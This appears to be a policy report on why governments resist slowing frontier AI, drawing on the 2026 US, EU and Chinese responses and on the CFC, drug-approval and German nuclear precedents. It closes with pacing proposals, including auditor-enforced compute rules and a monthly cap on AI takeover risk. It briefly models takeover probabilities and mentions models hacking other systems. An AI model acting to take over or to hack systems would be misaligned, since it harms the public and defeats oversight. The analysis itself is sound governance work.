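The companies that paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 kept their customers and investors. A government that slows AI risks other losses, including tax receipts, export earnings, jobs and influence over other states. Governments' choices between conflicting aims are better evidence of their priorities than the reasons officials gave.

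### President Trump's refusal

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 26 September, after a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as Al Jazeera reported in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

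Rivalry with China was his most frequent reason, but he gave others.

- He denied the danger. In a telephone call to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, during a conference, he called the warnings "a hoax".
- He said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, in a post quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).
- He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", a remark that appears in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

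The remark about bankruptcy comes closest to the incompatibility argument, though it concerns the survival of firms rather than the country's growth. The president's denial of danger matters more, because if he sees no danger, he has no reason to give up even a little growth. His refusal therefore does not show how much growth he would give up if he believed the warnings.

Growth is nevertheless an official aim of American AI policy. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, from the US Department of Commerce, says AI could speed up reindustrialisation and economic growth. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the United States and partner countries commit to cooperating on supply chains and say they expect growth "across all levels of the global AI supply chain". Concern for growth plausibly contributed to Trump's refusal, but he did not give it as his main reason.

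Other Republicans also pointed to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose the race with China if Congress rushed to regulate. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. Sacks would be unlikely to say this if he thought the economy depended on the speed of these companies, unless he expected them not to slow down.

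### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord has four layers of control. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, prints much of the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

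1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

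The Accord sets no limit on the speed of development and no penalty for violations. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, so companies can pass very different tests and make the same claim. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". The text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

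The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, and this legal risk led Amodei to ask for a waiver.

The administration has since created two more bodies, neither of which has the job of slowing research. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, but its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. A Justice Department task force followed on 5 November to deal with fraudsters, criminals and foreign states that misuse the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*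 (2026).

### What Congress could do

Some members of Congress want the government to have much stronger powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers several of their bills. A Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, and it has co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop internal research as well as public releases, but only in an emergency.

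The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to oversee it. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The European Union uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that threshold, so the bill would cover practically every new frontier model.

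Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everybody votes. With 56 senators, Democrats would be 11 short, and many of them might not support a pause. A law that limits the pace of research would therefore need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

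One attempt at a compromise is already losing Republican support. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes.

### China's reply and its own aims

China also rejected Amodei's plan. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to NDTV. He did not mention growth. The plan also included tighter controls on chip exports, so China had grounds to object whatever it thought of slowing down.

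China's economic plans for AI focus more on adoption than on frontier research. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could probably meet much of that target with existing models. Limiting frontier research would therefore threaten its stated growth aims less than limiting deployment would, although the government also wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones. The government already puts control ahead of speed in some areas. Since 2023, it has required security assessments for many public chatbots.

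After the September summit, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement included no limit on development. The next day, Trump said he would "rather not integrate" AI work with China, because a country in the lead does not open up to its rivals. By the same reasoning, a country that is behind will not agree to stay there, so a deal is unlikely unless one side changes its mind about who is ahead or how great the danger is.

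### The European postponement

In Europe, growth was more openly one of the reasons for loosening restraint. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit, to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these duties would have applied. It moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delays are 16 and 12 months, respectively.

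The European Commission gave two reasons for the change: the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and it was concerned about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in his 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies, and he later asked for a pause in the high-risk rules. In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, wrote to ask for a two-year delay. The Commission made its proposal four months later. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but the missing standards would have justified some delay even without it.

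The Omnibus is weak evidence that governments cannot restrain frontier AI, because the duties it postponed fall mainly on those who build and use AI for particular purposes. Those duties would have imposed costs on thousands of European companies. The Omnibus kept the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025 and fall mostly on a few American companies. It also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

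### State laws and the revolt against data centres

American states have done more than the federal government to regulate AI developers. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois requires safety audits. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. These laws make it harder for companies to hide dangers, but they do not limit how fast companies may develop AI.

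In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger Californian bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and could have made them liable for catastrophic harm. His stated reason was that it regulated models by size instead of by the risk of their use. In his veto message, he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not say that the bill would cost the state money, though readers may infer an economic motive from that remark.

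Restrictions on data centres have gone much further. In November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where Granville, Piqua and several other towns banned data centres outright and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on the centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can lift it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026).

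Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen found some permits were still being issued, and that the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was "in name only", promised a real moratorium and won.

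Texas has 22.8 per cent of the data centre capacity planned in the United States, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have promised pauses on large centres. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reported that, of the 34 winning candidates for governor whom one tracker assessed, 12 supported bans or moratoria and 32 wanted tighter rules of some kind.

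These politicians chose restraint even though construction was adding to growth at the time. Capital Economics' estimate of the effect of a fall in AI spending implies that losing all of Texas's share would reduce growth by a little over 0.2 percentage points, a risk that a government would not take if it always put growth first.

The voters, however, were complaining mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and were not trying to slow AI research. A data centre imposes these harms on its neighbours, while most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the cost of living and other issues ranked higher. The results support the view that governments will restrain an industry when its harms are local and visible. Capability research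 causes few such harms to people nearby, and a town council has no power over what happens on servers in another state.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Does it limit the pace of research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing, but it adds checks | No |
| California and New York laws | In force, or from January 2027 | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | No |
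| Local measures of November 2026 | 40 of 41 went against the industry, though some are advisory | New data centres | Indirectly |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Yes |

Even the effect on construction may be modest. The capacity being built in the United States rose by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026, while opposition was growing. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, and some local limits last only 180 days. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that analysts interviewed by Reuters expect tighter regulation more than broad bans, and think projects may move to other states. Limits on new building could also make existing data centres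 more valuable, since their owners would face less competition and could charge higher rents.

### What public budgets would lose

A government is fiscally dependent on AI if its budget relies on income that the industry generates. This dependence varies widely, and California's is among the greatest.

California taxes gains on shares at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 per cent. If Californians sold AI shares at a gain of $100 billion in one year, the state could collect up to $13.3 billion, about 6 per cent of its general budget of roughly $230 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in 2024 that share-based pay at a few technology companies supplied about a tenth of the income tax withheld from wages.

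This income can fall quickly. State revenue from capital gains and stock options fell from about $17 billion in the financial year 2000–01 to around $5 billion two years later, after internet shares collapsed. California must also pass a balanced budget, so it cannot simply borrow to cover a shortfall as the federal government does. It has reserves, but a long fall in revenue would force it to cut spending or raise taxes. Yet California was the first state to regulate frontier developers, which suggests that fiscal dependence affects how strict regulation is but does not prevent it.

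Taiwan and South Korea depend on AI through exports. According to their governments' figures, Taiwan's exports rose by about 35 per cent in 2025 to some $640 billion, roughly 70 per cent of its GDP, largely because of demand for AI chips and servers. South Korea exported about $173 billion worth of chips, nearly a quarter of all its exports. If a slowdown cut those chip exports by a fifth, South Korea would lose about $35 billion in sales, or nearly 2 per cent of GDP. The loss of national income would be somewhat smaller, because chip makers would also import less. Neither government could veto an American limit on research, but both could press the US government to soften it.

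The US federal budget is much less exposed. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office projected a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the year and economic growth of about 1.8 per cent a year over most of the coming decade, with only a small contribution from AI. Based on the forecasts by Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs described earlier, a two-year delay in productivity gains would eventually leave output between 0.3 and 3 per cent lower. Federal revenue is about 17.5 per cent of GDP, so the government would lose between $16 billion and $160 billion a year, or 1 to 8 per cent of the present deficit. A collapse in share prices would cost the government more for a time.

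The federal government could borrow even the larger amount, though this would add to a debt that the Office already expects to reach about 120 per cent of GDP by 2036. If the government had counted on AI to make the economy grow faster than that debt, a permanent limit would be a far greater problem than a delay.

### Income, rivalry and lobbying

Politicians may refuse a slowdown because it would reduce national income, because it would help a rival state, or because companies have persuaded or paid them to refuse. In public debate, people often treat these motives as one because all three usually favour fast development, but they sometimes lead to different decisions.

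| Situation | If income decides | If rivalry decides | If lobbying decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule limits research but allows sales and construction | The government may accept it | It refuses unless rivals are bound too | It follows the firms with most influence |
| China accepts a limit that others can check | The government still refuses if the cost is high | It accepts | It still refuses if influential firms object |
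| A chip company wants to sell advanced chips to China | The government allows it | It forbids it | It allows it |
| Leading developers ask for a slowdown | The government refuses if the cost is high | It refuses unless rivals are bound too | It agrees, unless other firms have more influence |

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump also announced that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from these sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would hardly have done this. The administration's defenders argue that selling chips keeps Chinese companies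 dependent on American technology. That would make the decision compatible with rivalry, but the argument also serves Nvidia's interests.

In the other case, in September, several leading developers asked for a slowdown and the administration refused. The refusal is evidence against the idea that the administration simply does what AI companies want. Lobbying could still have influenced the decision, because Nvidia benefits from selling more chips and Huang opposed the slowdown.

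Campaign spending is even harder to interpret. Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the midterms, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), yet he had supported Amodei's call seven weeks before the vote. A campaign group quoted in the article claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1, but the companies' side lost nearly every vote. Money may still have more influence in private meetings with officials than in public campaigns, where voters can judge by their own electricity bills.

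Congress will have chances to produce better evidence about why governments resist slowing AI. Democrats plan to investigate the chip export decisions, and internal records could show whether officials discussed tax revenue, military advantage or requests from companies. If legislators whose states earn the most from AI oppose limits more than others do, even after researchers account for donations and views on China, that would suggest that income influences their votes. An investment bust could also provide evidence, because a government that had refused a slowdown to protect growth would then have less reason to refuse, while concerns about China would remain.

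## How earlier profitable technologies were slowed

The last premise of the incompatibility argument is that those who lose enough from a slowdown will block it, evade it or abandon it. AI has a short record so far, but older industries have longer ones. Governments have restricted chlorofluorocarbons, new medicines in the United States and nuclear power in Germany, even though companies had a lot of money at stake each time. I chose these cases because their outcomes are well documented. All three ended in restraint, so they can show what happened to the companies that stood to lose, but not how often restraint succeeds.

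### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had the most to lose from limits on CFCs, because it had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont went from opposing limits to asking for them.

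DuPont at first promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and lobbied for a delay of two or three years while scientists investigated. It warned that businesses connected with CFCs added $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. Consumer companies began to drop CFC aerosols in 1975 anyway, and the US government then banned most of them. European governments did not follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. They had too many factories, and for more than a decade CFC prices only kept up with inflation.

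By the late 1970s DuPont had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. The company's managers expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing, but they preferred a worldwide limit set by treaty, which would also bind European producers. They expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but only once governments had made CFCs scarce. Few other companies could make the substitutes, so DuPont would face less competition. Customers could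 afford the higher price. If refrigerant makes up 0.5 per cent of the cost of a refrigerator, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 4.5 per cent to that cost.

DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFCs in September 1986. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted deeper cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace that quotes the letter. Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its executives said that only the science had changed their minds. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to the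 commercial plans of 1986. The two explanations are hard to separate because each new finding also made stricter rules more likely.

The United States implemented the treaty with tradable allowances. From 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency gave existing producers and importers free allowances based on their business in 1986, and it reduced the total over time. A company that switched from CFCs early could sell its spare allowances. Limiting the supply would also have raised prices and given producers a windfall, so Congress added an excise tax that began at $1.37 a pound in 1990. (Maxwell and Briscoe place the tax in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but Congress passed it in a 1989 budget law.) Suppose a pound of CFCs cost 60 cents to make and scarcity pushed its price up to $2. The producer would gain $1.40 a pound without the tax but only 3 cents with it. Buyers would pay $2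 either way, because the allowances fix the supply.

Trade measures made it costly to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and later imports of some products that contained them, so countries that refused to join lost customers. The OECD called this use of trade restrictions novel and counted 163 countries that had ratified the treaty. A fund also offered poorer countries up to $240 million in its first three years, so the trade measures were not the only reason to join.

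DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or DuPont's replacements, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress also restricted some of the substitutes because they still damaged ozone. The substitute that carmakers chose, HFC-134a, is a powerful greenhouse gas, so protecting the ozone layer this way caused more global warming than using a cleaner substitute would have.

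### Proof that a drug works

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found, within at most 180 days, that the company had not shown it was safe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year required proof that the drug also worked, removed the deadline, and let the FDA stop or change human trials.

Senator Estes Kefauver mainly wanted to lower drug prices, and his bill lacked support until thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, so the scandal helped pass a rule aimed largely at a different problem. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, Congress removed most of the bill's provisions on price competition before passing it. Drug companies therefore faced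 stricter testing but could still set their own prices.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a chemical never sold before from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated how many they would have introduced without the 1962 drug amendments, using a model built from earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

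Peltzman then compared the law's costs and benefits for patients in 1970. They lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million because less competition kept prices higher. They saved at most $100 million to $150 million on useless drugs, and he thought this estimate should be cut by more than half. The net cost was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. These figures leave out unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which matter most in an argument about safety. Peltzman studied those drugs separately and concluded that including them made the law look worse.

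Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's model includes only the demand for drugs, so it attributes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries, tests for side effects became more expensive, and thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious. Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had experienced the same changes but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain, which suggests that the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

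Their full estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3 times, accounting for more than a third of the total rise in cost. They also deliberately chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect. Peltzman was probably right that the law substantially discouraged new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

Peltzman nevertheless concluded that the amendments "have not hurt drug producers". A company with drugs already on sale faced fewer new competitors, and patents kept cheap copies away. But a patent's term keeps running while the company tests its drug. In 1984 the Hatch-Waxman Act restored up to five years of patent life lost to testing and review, and in return made it easier to sell generic copies afterwards. Blau, Lyman and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*, describe this as a balance between the rights of the original makers and affordable drugs.

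Longer protection makes up for only part of a delay, because the extra income comes last and is discounted most. In one version of their model, Grabowski and colleagues assume that the average lag between research spending and sale rose from 2.5 to 8 years. Suppose a 17-year patent starts when a company spends the money, and the drug earns $100 million a year from its launch until the patent expires. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the patent is worth $619 million with the shorter lag and $282 million with the longer one. Another five years of protection raise the value to only $361 million, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Even so, Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that companies did more work on certain antibiotics after a law roughly doubled their period of exclusive sale.

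The FDA still requires proof but has shortened the wait for many drugs. More than half of the products it approved from 1980 to 2022 had used a faster route or a special status, such as the one for rare diseases, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed nuclear power stations that were still working. In 2002, after negotiating with the operators, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, but reversed itself a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. Eight reactors shut immediately, according to Nuclear News' *Germany settles with utilities over nuclear phaseout* (2021), and the other nine had to close by the end of 2022.

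E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall sued over this decision, and by 2016 a German newspaper put their claims at about €19 billion, according to the news service Clean Energy Wire. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest court, upheld most of the phase-out but found that it partly violated the right to property (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). The government owed compensation to companies that could not produce all the electricity they had been allotted in 2002, and to those that had invested because of the 2010 extension. E.ON said it had spent several hundred million euros because of the extension (statement reprinted in FluxEnergie, *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*).

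Parliament passed an amendment in 2018 to fix this. Two years later the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the amendment had never taken effect and that parliament still had to act (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.428 billion (ANSA, *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear*, 2021), and in return they agreed to drop all their legal actions.

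Vattenfall's share was €1.42 billion and RWE's was €880 million, while EnBW got €80 million and E.ON only €42.5 million, as DW reported in *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. According to World Nuclear News' *Vattenfall proves German compensation plan is flawed*, Vattenfall received the most because its rivals could use their remaining quotas in reactors that stayed open longer, while Vattenfall argued that it could not. Vattenfall's chief executive told S&P Global that the deal reflected a conservative reading of the court's decisions but was acceptable.

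The settlement was about an eighth of what the companies had reportedly claimed, and it came ten years after the first closures, so compensation ended the dispute but did not secure the companies' consent. The last reactors shut in April 2023, three and a half months late, after Russia had cut gas supplies. The payment was a small part of the total cost. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost billions of dollars a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

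### Four conditions that made restraint easier

The three histories suggest four conditions that reduce resistance: companies have something else profitable to sell, the rule binds all their rivals, outsiders can check whether they comply, and investors keep some of their returns or receive compensation.

| Condition | CFCs | US drugs | German nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable substitute | Yes, once CFCs became scarce | Drugs already on sale | Partly, from other power stations | Existing models |
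| Rule that binds all rivals | Almost worldwide | Everyone selling in the US | German reactors only | None |
| Verifiable conduct | Mostly | Yes, before sale | Yes | Releases, but hardly research |
| Compensation or protected returns | Free allowances, with most of the windfall taxed | Patents and exclusivity | €2.4 billion, ten years later | No special protection |

A government can act before all of these conditions hold. German utilities were compensated only after a decade in court, and American drug companies waited 22 years for Congress to restore lost patent time. These cases count against the premise that companies will block any rule that costs them enough. But the companies in the earlier cases also had other income. CFCs, for example, brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI.

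Frontier developers could keep selling their existing models under a limit on research. As with drugs, established products might earn more if fewer new ones appeared. The leading developers would also have DuPont's reason to ask for a rule if it required safety work that they did better than their rivals. Critics who call pacing a cartel may therefore be right about some companies' motives, but the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer even though DuPont expected to profit from it. The excise tax shows that a government can keep such a rule and take back most of the windfall.

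No rule yet binds all frontier developers to a slower pace. Limiting only some of them could move business to the rest, as the American ban on CFC aerosols moved business to Europe. The Montreal Protocol, which used trade measures, did not have this effect. The nearest equivalent to those measures would be to offer access to advanced chips in return for accepting a common limit. So far, the United States has restricted chip exports to hold China back and has not made such an offer.

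Verification is harder for AI than in any of the older cases. Inspectors can see whether a reactor is running. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in 2019 they traced a suspicious rise in emissions to eastern China. A drug company must submit its evidence before it can sell a drug, and a similar rule could work for releases of AI models. But a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, whereas an unapproved drug earns its maker nothing. The FDA's power over trials is a closer precedent for limits on research, because it applies as soon as an experiment could harm people, as OpenAI's test of hacking skills did in July.

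If a government closed AI data centres, compensation on the German pattern would be expensive. An eighth of the $417 billion that Anthropic alone has firmly agreed to spend on compute would be about $52 billion. The comparison is rough, because the German claims were for losses and Anthropic's figure is total spending. A limit on research would cost much less. Under the German rulings, a government can owe compensation when it changes policy after its promises led companies to invest. Governments that now encourage data centres could face similar claims. American courts, however, rarely award compensation for a rule that only reduces profits.

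### Growth, military power and visible harm

AI matters more to the whole economy than these industries did. The $8 billion that DuPont attributed to CFC-related business was about half of one per cent of American GDP in 1975. Americans spent about the same share of GDP on drugs in 1970. The largest data centre companies' spending in 2026 equals more than 2.5 per cent of GDP, although some of that goes abroad. The productivity lost to a delay could be worth even more. CFCs also did a narrow job that other chemicals could do. If AI can improve most kinds of work, no single substitute could make up for the losses from a long delay.

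Military rivalry is a greater obstacle. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could keep using cheap refrigerants but gained no power over its neighbours, whereas a country outside an AI agreement might gain a military lead that no ban on its exports would offset. Ozone loss and an AI catastrophe could both harm every country, wherever they began. That gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but only if they believe in the danger. Arms control treaties are a better guide to restraint between military rivals, though they seldom threaten a country's growth.

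In each case, an alarming event also came before the rule. The public had seen pictures of babies harmed by thalidomide, maps of the ozone hole and the ruined reactors at Fukushima. None of these was a domestic disaster for the government that acted, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole when governments signed the treaty. A frightening event elsewhere can therefore be enough to prompt a rule. The attack on Hugging Face led companies to pause some of their work, but it has not yet led to a law that limits the pace of AI research.

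## Rules that limit the pace of development but allow sales

When the 1962 amendments made new drugs harder to introduce, American drug companies kept earning from established ones. AI developers might likewise accept limits on capability research if they could keep selling the models they already have. Most attempts to reconcile a slowdown with growth dependence start from this idea. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Once research passed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

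### The AI Futures Project's four options

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules that the government could impose on American companies, with numbers given as examples. Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would enforce most of the rules.

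| Rule | Example | What auditors must observe | Income that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models | Sales of existing models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips, and whether it publishes the safety work | Sales of existing models and of slowly improving ones |
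| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which model does each piece of research | Current sales, and sales of new models when they arrive |
| Cap on risk | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Sales that the assessors consider safe enough |

The simplest rule is a pause on development, which the AI Futures Project sees as a stopgap. Companies could weaken it by stockpiling training data beforehand. They could also sell model access to an outside firm, which could use it to generate training data and send the data back. To prevent this, the rule would have to bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

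Minimum shares for safety research would leave 5 per cent of compute for capability research. But the two kinds of research often look alike. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the work done with the safety share. A company that used that work to improve its models would then pay the full cost and give every competitor the benefit too. However, companies might keep their production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it. The group would allow some exceptions and start with a share of about 5 per cent.

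The lag would stop a developer from using its newest model to build the next one. It threatens income least, because the developer can still train and sell new models. If AI speeds up research only a little, the lag has little effect, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near would lose little by agreeing to it.

The AI Futures Project prefers the cap on risk, if assessors can apply it well. A cap would slow developers most when the danger was greatest, whereas minimum shares cause most of their delay early, when models are less dangerous. A cap would also let a company move faster by showing that its work was safe. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

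A monthly cap on risk also doesn't limit the total risk, which grows as development takes longer. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance that AI takes over is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under the cap. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the total would reach about 42 per cent in 18 months. If the cap stretched development to 30 months, the total would be about 60 per cent, and keeping it at 40 per cent would require a monthly limit of about 0.6 per cent for each company.

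### A limit on the growth of training runs

An older proposal needs much less judgment from auditors. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, suggested that the compute in the largest training runs should grow by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is 58 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the actual growth at about fourfold a year. Over five years, the limit would allow a tenfold increase, compared with a roughly thousandfold increase at the actual rate.

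Nardo fixed the starting point at the beginning of 2022 so that nobody could win a looser limit by delaying negotiations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released two weeks before the proposal, exceeded the limit and would have had to wait until March 2029. One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* objected that companies without a model of that size would have to accept second place for six years. Others feared an overhang, because the supply of chips might grow faster than the limit and let somebody rush ahead. A regulator would also have to measure progress in methods. If a new method halved the compute needed for a given result, Nardo would count each training run that used it as twice as large.

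Nardo also argued that a slowdown would cost the economy very little, because people and firms need five to ten years to adapt to something like ChatGPT. The evidence for this is mixed, since Anthropic's customers moved to its new models quickly but AI has not yet clearly raised productivity.

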